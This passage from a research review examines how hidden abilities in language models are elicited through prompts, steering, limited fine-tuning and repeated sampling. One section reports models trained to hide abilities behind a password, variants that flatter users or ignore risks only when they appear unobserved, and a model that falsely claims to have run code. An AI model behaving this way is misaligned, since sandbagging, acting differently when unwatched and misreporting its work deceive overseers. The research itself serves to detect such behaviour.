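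The feature responds to more than the look of step-by-step text. When a prompt asked the model to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Therefore" but no calculation, the feature was less active than under a direct prompt. With the prompt held fixed, its activity didn't predict which answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the feature indicates whether the model has entered a reasoning mode, not how well it reasons.

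They also ran the experiment in reverse, giving Qwen3 4B the step-by-step prompt while suppressing 25 of these features. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1% even though the model wrote slightly more (479 tokens, up from 421), so length alone was clearly not enough to maintain accuracy. However, they suppressed the features while the model read the question as well as while it answered, so the intervention may have damaged more than its reasoning.

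Increasing the features gave little or no gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The researchers attribute this to the test depending less on multi-step reasoning. But with the step-by-step prompt, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The Qwen models' responses averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a length limit cut many of them off before the answer. A version of Llama 8B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 3,500 tokens per question, and the same kind of intervention raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% from step-by-step prompting. Increasing the features may therefore help on GPQA too, if models have enough tokens to finish their reasoning.

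### A base model guided through its solution

One push at the start can't show whether a base model has all the skills of a model with extensive training in reasoning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with "thinking" models, which developers make by training a base model further to write long reasoning. They tried to turn the base model into the thinking model by steering it as it wrote:

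1. A sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, the researchers trained a vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when a program adds it to the model's internal state.
3. During the test, the base model wrote the solution while the thinking model read along. If both favoured the same next token, the program did nothing.
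4. If they disagreed, the thinking model's internal state determined the category, and the program added the matching vector to the base model's state.

The results depended on how the thinking model had been trained. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing correct answers itself. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 69.5% on GSM8K alone and 95.5% with steering, compared with 97.2% for the thinking model. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, the scores were 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8% respectively. Across three tests and four pairs of base and thinking models of this type, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the two models. The program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

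Venhoff and colleagues put the figure at 11% for thinking models that learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They conclude that training with rewards mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches it new steps. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead have failed to capture what the imitating models learned.

Control tests on two of the reward-trained pairs show that the choice of step matters. Steering closed about 77% of the gap with the proper categories, but only 20% to 28% with random ones. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model do worse than it did with no steering.

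The thinking model could still be supplying part of the solution. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied to so few tokens, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. But a choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits, so the choices at 30 steered tokens in a 300-token solution could carry up to about 117 bits. A three-digit number takes only 10. They also trained the vectors to make the thinking model's next token more likely. This doesn't show that the thinking model passes on answers through the steering, but the small share of steered tokens doesn't rule it out.

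Even without any leak, the base model gets help deciding what to do next, which is a large part of reasoning. A student who can check a result when told to, but never thinks to do it, lacks a skill that matters in an exam. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the individual steps were latent, but weaker evidence that the whole ability was.

The experiment also doesn't test direct answers. The base model and its steered version received the same prompt and could each write up to 2,048 tokens, so the experiment compares worse reasoning with better reasoning, both written out.

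### A few hundred bytes of training

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a task, usually changes many of its parameters and can teach it new things. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits how much the model can learn by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

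If each parameter takes 16 bits, the 100 changed parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as a three-line prompt. That is enough for an instruction but not for a course in arithmetic, so the knowledge behind the first half of the gap must already have been in the model. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because 10,000 parameters hold 20,000 bytes, or several pages of text. That is enough for a short manual, though training is unlikely to use the space so efficiently.

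The paper fits a logistic curve to the relationship between recovery and the number of trained parameters. As that number grows, recovery rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The same pattern appeared across task formats, subject areas and model families. The paper proposes that the number of parameters needed could help distinguish elicitation, which gives access to knowledge already in the model, from teaching, which adds knowledge.

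A fine-tuning gap can also include formatting failures that tuning a few parameters could plausibly fix, such as text-davinci-002's trouble with yes-or-no answers on StrategyQA. The headline figures combine many kinds of task, so they don't show whether a tuned model gives better direct answers or writes better reasoning first. The pattern also held for reasoning models and when models had more computation at test time, which makes the result more general but still doesn't show which of the two improved.

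### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody has an independent record of what an ordinary model can do, so an elicitation method that finds nothing may have missed an ability. Researchers can get around this by planting an ability and hiding it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. They used standard password-locked models and a more resistant type built with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal states leading to a particular output.

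On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the full ability of both kinds of model, while steering the models' internal states failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-broken model could do; steering failed again, and so did prompting, though it had worked on the same type of model for multiple-choice questions. A failed search through prompts can therefore leave a real ability undetected, although these results don't establish how often prompting fails in general. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can do it. They also found signs that combining techniques works better than using one alone.

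When evaluators don't know what was planted in a model, they may not be able to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, address this by restricting the training and adding controls. They studied behaviours rather than skills. Each of five versions of Qwen3-8B had a hidden fault, such as flattering users or ignoring risks, that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. Each version was paired with a control model without the fault.

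Kane and colleagues tried ten prompting attacks, which either planted the opening words of a response or told the model to play another character. With all ten, the faulty models and their controls showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates. The researchers then trained every model on 450 open examples of the behaviour, letting only 5% of its parameters change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden fault picked up the behaviour more strongly than its control. The difference shrank when too many parameters could change, because the control could then learn the behaviour from scratch, and when too few could change, neither model learned anything.

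Planted abilities may not resemble natural ones. The researchers gave the planted ability a clean switch and trained the model not to show the ability without it. Nobody trained text-davinci-002 to hide its arithmetic, so a natural ability might be easier to find. It could also be harder to find, because it may have no single switch and may require the model to combine skills it has never used together.

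Kane and colleagues offer some evidence on this from two natural cases. In the first, a large automated search for prompts had already found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each of the three behaviours through an adapter, a small set of added weights. When they let only 5% of the adapter change, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced, while the other two behaviours reached 0%. In the second case, a Gemma model prone to expressing distress in long conversations needed fewer trainable parameters to show this behaviour than two models without that tendency.

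Natural and planted behaviours therefore look similar on this test. But there are only two natural cases, and researchers knew about both beforehand. The models could also already produce all of these behaviours in some form, and the question was how readily they did so. A skill such as solving long equations might look different on this test, because a model can't do it at all until every part of the skill works.

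### Steps that still have to be written

If a password-locked model picks the wrong option without the password and the right one with it, using a single token both times, the password adds no computation and the whole ability was latent. None of the triggers that raised GSM8K scores gives such a clear result, because the models still wrote out their working after false worked examples, an unusual first word or an increase in one feature. They needed no prompt to tell them how, which shows that they already had the disposition to reason. These experiments don't settle whether the models could also have reached the answers without writing out the working, and the little evidence they offer is mixed.

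Several of Wang and Zhou's responses to the question about glasses began with different words but went straight to an answer, and all of them gave $60. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, picking the response with the highest overall probability, which often misses the written reasoning, gave 37% correct. Greedy decoding gave 44%, and picking by confidence in the answer gave 72%. A new first word seems to have helped with arithmetic only when written reasoning followed it.

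Luo and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind. They asked a model what three wars are instances of. When the response began with any of the four top-ranked tokens, the model called the wars diplomatic initiatives or steps towards treaties. When it began with the eighth-ranked token, the model wrote "Historical wars" and then explained why. The correct answer came before the explanation, so the model didn't need the reasoning to produce it, though the explanation may have helped the program select it. The model only had to recognise the category, without working out intermediate results.

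The feature experiments provide weak evidence of a similar effect. As a comparison, the researchers shifted the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference between its states under direct and step-by-step prompts, without first breaking those states into features. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 50.8% to 56%, while the output stayed at three tokens. This gain is small and comes from a single run. Increasing the chosen feature raised accuracy more, to 61.6%, with 53 tokens of output.

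A stricter test would apply one of these triggers and then make the model answer immediately. If Llama 3.1 8B stayed near 24.5% on GSM8K with the feature increased, the written reasoning would be necessary for the gain under that trigger. If it came close to 73.3%, the model could compute the answers in one pass, and the direct prompt would have been failing to elicit them.

Sometimes a model needs to write only a few words before its answer to get the gain. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large whether various celebrities were born in an even or an odd year. Greedy decoding answered immediately and was right 57% of the time, when guessing would be right about 50% of the time. For Nicolas Cage, it answered "odd". When the response began with either of two other first words, the model wrote "1964" and then "an even year". Choosing the most confident of ten responses with different first words raised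 accuracy to 95%. The model could recall the birth years and tell even numbers from odd ones, but it did not reliably combine the two until it had written the year down.

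## Where reasoning prompts help, by task and by model generation

Comparisons across many tasks and models can help establish how widely each reading of prompting applies, which experiments with one trigger on school arithmetic don't show. The two readings predict different patterns. If written reasoning helps by adding serial computation, the gain should be large on problems with many dependent steps and small on questions that need one remembered fact. If the prompt helps by triggering a disposition to reason, it should stop mattering once developers train models to reason unasked.

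Both predictions can be true at once. "Let's think step by step" would then add little to a newer model's score, while forbidding the model to write out its reasoning would still lower the score sharply.

### Gains by type of task

The largest test of the first prediction was done before models trained to write long reasoning became common. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer on the same model and dataset, for a total of 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Written reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through several flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

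Published papers may favour tasks where reasoning prompts work. Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on questions from 20 datasets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for prompts without solved examples.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
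| Reasoning about stories and texts | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions came largely from calculation. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This sorting partly depends on whether the model wrote an equation, so it isn't neutral, but the result fits the rest of the table.

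Written reasoning could help a model decide what to calculate or help it carry out the calculation. To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a plan, which for mathematics was a short Python program. In one GSM8K question, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%, so a correct plan divides 48 by 1.2. The model then either answered directly from its plan or worked through it in writing. In a third version, the researchers ran the program.

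On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain. Working through the plan in writing did better, and running it as a program usually did best. The written text therefore helped mainly by carrying out steps, as we would expect if writing adds serial computation.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) is a partial replication on 25 tasks. It tests two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Sprague and colleagues had already tested the Llama model. The table gives percentage accuracy on some of the tasks, first with a direct answer and then with written reasoning.

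| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with several operations | 0 → 66 | 2 → 89 |
| Tracking three swapped objects | 33 → 63 | 27 → 82 |
| Tracking five swapped objects | 16 → 58 | 19 → 84 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 16 → 45 | 13 → 74 |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 51 → 74 | 76 → 88 |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 30 → 42 | 50 → 52 |
| Yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA | 64 → 75 | 69 → 74 |
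| Recommending a film | 63 → 53 | 66 → 60 |

Tracking swapped objects is the cups problem from the theory of serial computation. When models answer directly, they are about as accurate as guessing, whether there are three, five or seven objects. Writing out the steps improves accuracy in all three cases.

The gain doesn't always grow with the number of steps, though. When the models ordered objects from clues, the gain shrank as the number of objects grew from three to seven, because accuracy with written reasoning fell too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports the same pattern as puzzles get harder, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. On easy puzzles the model did as well or better without reasoning, on medium ones reasoning helped, and on the hardest ones both versions failed.

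The label "symbolic" is also too broad. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) covers nine tasks that require a model to infer a rule from examples, and direct answers beat written reasoning by 5.1 points on average. The relative difference was largest on symbolic puzzles, including ARC, where the model infers how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. This is likely because the hard part of these puzzles is spotting the pattern, whereas in arithmetic the model knows the rule and has to apply it several times.

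### Remembering a single fact

The prediction is less accurate for recall. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), summarising an earlier benchmark, lists simple factual questions among those that gain little from reasoning. However, in two other papers from 2026, reasoning produced clear gains on questions that ask for one fact.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it, without reasoning, after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model would not count as knowing where the band Oasis played its first gig if it could name the Boardwalk club when asked about Oasis but could not name Oasis when asked which band played its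 first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. These facts were latent in a strong sense, since the models could produce them without any written reasoning when given the Wikipedia passage. However, the passage supplied helpful context that the question alone lacked.

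Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. In one of their two test sets, nine in ten questions needed only one fact, and reasoning helped those at least as much as the rest. Splitting a question into steps therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase just once helped less, so the gain didn't come only from putting the model in the mode its training had favoured. But the repeated phrase never matched real reasoning, and on the first test set, repetition beyond about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

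The reasoning often listed related facts. The researchers extracted a short list of these facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain, so the model's own text had served as a better prompt. Generating that text added computation, which brought out knowledge the model had already stored, so neither explanation is sufficient alone.

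Sprague and colleagues may have found so little gain on knowledge because all their knowledge datasets were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues found that models had trouble answering questions in the reverse direction but no extra trouble recognising the right answer in a list. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a failure of recall that reasoning would fix.

Some apparent gains on recall may come from models attempting more questions rather than recalling more facts. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer more than 58% of questions with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it gave more false answers.

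### When the sentence stops mattering

For the second prediction, the relevant baseline is a model that gets only the question, with no instructions on how to respond. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this baseline with "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K. The sentence added 14.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, but only 2.3 points each for Qwen 2.5 7B and Mathstral, a model that Mistral tuned for mathematics.

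Prompts have less room to help when scores are already close to 100%, so the share of errors removed is a useful comparison. The sentence removed 43% of Llama's errors, 20% of Qwen's and 14% of Mathstral's, which means its effect shrank even after allowing for the higher baselines.

Worked examples, once the more powerful method, could lower scores. Mathstral scored 83.8% with the question alone but at most 74.2% with human-written solutions in the prompt. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style distracts a model that already writes good solutions. The scoring method can exaggerate the drop. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the example's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer.

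In Khan's *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a step-by-step prompt raised GSM8K accuracy from 86% to 91% for GPT-4o-mini, from 88% to 93% for GPT-4o and from 97% to 99% for GPT-5, in single runs on a sample of 100 problems. On 1,317 problems, the prompt raised GPT-5 from 94.0% to 96.4%, which removed 39% of its errors. On the 100-problem sample, it removed 36% of GPT-4o-mini's errors and 42% of GPT-4o's, so these results aren't evidence that the prompt itself became less effective.

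Khan's main claim concerns a stricter prompt that told the model to use only the numbers in the problem and no common sense. This prompt scored four points higher than the simple step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o but 2.4 points lower on GPT-5. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5 took this to mean three years old instead of the expected two. The finding is plausible but needs replication, especially because the reported GPT-5 version label is dated ten months before that model's release.

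None of these baselines stopped a model from reasoning. The table shows what happens to accuracy on GSM8K (in per cent) when a prompt does. It combines the results of Pushkin and colleagues with those of Mehrafarin and Konstas, who used the same two models.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 9 | 20 | Mehrafarin and Konstas |
| Question alone | 67.3 | 88.6 | Pushkin and colleagues |
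| "Let's think step by step" | 81.4 | 90.9 | Pushkin and colleagues |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 85 | 90 | Mehrafarin and Konstas |

Asking Qwen for reasoning raises its score by about two points, while forbidding reasoning lowers it by almost 70. These results come from two papers with different wordings, but the papers' scores with reasoning are close, so such differences can't explain a gap this large. Qwen still needs to write out the steps, but it now does so without being prompted.

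Llama may not need to write out all of its reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that changing its internal state once before it answered could raise its average on the 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, with only 19 tokens of output. But they built a separate change for each question from internal states they already knew led to the correct answer. Averaging the changes across a task removed the gain, so the method doesn't show that Llama could have reached those answers with so little output unaided.

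### The same model with reasoning off

Many newer models let an evaluator switch reasoning on or off and compare the two modes on the same weights. This avoids a mistake that *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) documents in its own earlier analysis. Reasoning models had scored about two points below chat models at giving emotional support, so reasoning seemed to do harm. But 11 comparisons that switched reasoning on and off within the same models showed no effect, and the paper withdrew the claim.

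Comparisons of this kind again give results that vary by task:

- In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but it lowered scores on simpler sentiment tasks in 36% to 57% of comparisons.
- In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted how individual people answered a survey, reasoning moved accuracy by at most two points and took 3 to 21 times as long.
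- In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the characters of a text, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without reasoning and 81.9% with it when the prompt contained one example. Much of the loss came from checking for palindromes.

A person checks a palindrome letter by letter, but a transformer can compare all the pairs of letters in parallel, so the task needs little serial depth. The palindrome result is therefore awkward for a simple serial account that counts the steps a person would take, because that count is an unreliable guide to what a model has to write down.

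A small difference between results with reasoning on and off doesn't prove that written steps are unnecessary, because the model can often still write some with reasoning off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that skips the long reasoning phase but still lets the model write out a solution. Turning reasoning off also doesn't show what the model was like before its developer trained it to reason. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) makes this point about Claude, whose base model isn't available to outside researchers.

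Training also complicates comparisons between tasks. Developers train models heavily on written solutions to mathematical problems, so reasoning may help most in mathematics partly because models have practised it there. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports results for two differently trained models on the same task. Reasoning added about five points to the score of Qwen3, which its developer had trained to reason, while a step-by-step prompt lowered Llama 3.1's score from 30.0% to 27.4%. On another test set, reasoning raised Llama's score from 12.8% to 36.3%, so the direction of the effect also depended on the questions.

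A better test of serial computation would keep the subject fixed and vary only the number of dependent steps. The task of tracking swapped objects comes close, but the accuracy of direct answers is already near chance with three objects, the fewest tested, so the results can't show how many steps are too many for one pass. If a model doesn't support direct answers, an outside evaluator can't directly measure how much of its score depends on written reasoning. *The Curse of CoT* left out OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because neither supported direct answers.

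## Repeated sampling as a measure of hidden ability

An evaluator who suspects that a low score hides an ability can run the same prompt hundreds of times, instead of looking for a better one, and check whether any of the answers is correct. If one is, the model could produce it without new wording. But enough attempts will also produce correct answers by luck, so the success may reflect the size of the search more than the model's ability.

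### At least one correct answer in k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1% chance per attempt gives a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A program that guesses at random among four options has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

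In practice, p is unknown. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, because each problem then counts as simply solved or unsolved. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew more samples than they needed and used this formula for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples, c is the number of correct ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 77.8%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67.2%. The simpler formula is too low on average because pass@k rises more slowly as p grows, so overestimating p raises the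 result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

Pass@k also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampler picks less probable tokens. For one of OpenAI's Codex programming models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, since at least one attempt is more likely to succeed when they vary.

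Coverage, selection and reliability are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Selection is picking a correct sample from those generated. Reliability is how often a single attempt at a given problem succeeds.

Codex-S, the strongest model in the same paper, shows how far coverage and selection can differ. On 164 hand-written programming problems, it solved 37.7% in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average token probability from each set of 100, without running the tests, solved 44.5%.

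*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates reliability with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both average 50% in one attempt, but in ten attempts A solves 99.9% of the problems at least once and B still solves only half.

### Correct answers that nobody can pick out

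*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how coverage grows with up to 10,000 samples per problem on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. These models are now old, but this pattern is why later researchers treated pass@k as a measure of hidden ability.

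Coverage c often followed the curve c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Fitting this curve to the two SWE-bench results gives about 39% coverage after 25 attempts. If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, coverage would be almost 99% by then. The slower growth implies that the problems differed greatly in difficulty, with some solved in a few attempts and others almost never solved.

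Programming and formal proofs have automatic checkers, so greater coverage leads directly to more solved problems. Ordinary mathematics questions have no such checker. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the best method tested for choosing an answer without knowing the solution improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A correct answer that appears in 1% of samples will rarely win a vote, and a second model trained to score answers didn't reliably identify such answers either.

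To check whether correct answers were just lucky, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and judged over 90% sound. Of the 15 solutions to problems the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 were sound and one was faulty. The other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, is a more doubtful case. Its score on MATH rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, but neither it nor any larger Pythia model solved any problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Guessing would produce the same contrast, since many mathematics answers are short numbers, while guessing almost never produces a working program. They inspected the reasoning of only the much stronger Llama model, so Pythia's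 57% is weak evidence of mathematical skill.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct, and 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. If a test accepts one wrong program in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 1,000 wrong attempts.

### Do base models already solve what trained models solve?

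Repeated sampling became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes correct responses more likely. Models trained this way become much better at solving mathematics problems in a single attempt. The dispute is over whether they learn to solve new problems or become more consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally.

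*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

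One of their experiments tracked Qwen2.5-7B through training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

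Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes the base model's existing solutions more likely, but that the model loses some of the rarer ones.

They supported this by comparing which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. For two AIME problems, they also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the solutions the base model tended to write itself, though two problems are too few to support a general claim.

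By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k. This fits the difference Venhoff and colleagues found between training with rewards and training by imitation.

The training method helps explain the result. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that common versions of the method compare several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yue and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem in the Omni-MATH experiment. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer only 7.7% of the time, so training seldom reinforces the rarest solutions.

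Base models do not always overtake trained ones, however. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on MATH500, all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at k = 256. On the new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six scored higher. These near-ties still suggest that training added little coverage, but they don't suggest that training always reduces coverage.

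The right-hand ends of the curves are also noisier than they look, because n equals k there. With no samples beyond k to average over, the estimator gives each problem either 0 or 1. On AIME, one lucky sample on one problem moves the score by 3.3 points.

### Lucky answers and reliable ones

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would find the answer to about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, the maximum Yue and colleagues allowed. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a correct final answer can still be weak evidence of ability when a model gets that many attempts.

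To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a base model occasionally got right without any written reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 of 30 problems looked similar. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests.

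Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a score called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. Because reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical, they used a smaller reasoning model as the judge and checked some of its verdicts themselves. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook the same trained model on AIME when only answers counted.

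Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding a model only for right answers can favour correct reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are correct, and that correct chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The average is higher for correct chains and lower for faulty ones, so training makes correct chains more common.

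The proof is a good reason to expect better reasoning after training, but it is compatible with what Yue and colleagues claim. A chain that the model never samples earns no reward, so the proof doesn't show that training creates new kinds of solution. The lead on CoT-Pass@K is harder to reconcile with their claim, though it depends on the judge. At k = 1,024, a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts even one faulty solution.

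Dragoi and colleagues instead make reliability explicit with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%, so pass@256 barely distinguishes a problem that a model solves once in 50 attempts from one it solves every time.

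They tested this on problems whose answers the model was unlikely to have seen in training. One test set of probability questions contained only 30 different answers, and the base model eventually answered every problem correctly. The table shows results, in per cent, on five harder sets that differed from the training problems. GRPO is a widely used training algorithm, and KL-Cov is a variant meant to keep the model's attempts varied.

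| Model | One attempt | Solved in at least 20% of attempts | Solved in at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| Trained with GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| Trained with KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

The base model solved almost no problems reliably, and the trained model solved more. However, on another version of the probability questions, the base model still led when the threshold was below 1%. Cover@τ is therefore consistent with the finding about large k, and it shows that the base model's advantage there consists of problems it almost always gets wrong.

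### Training that may reach further

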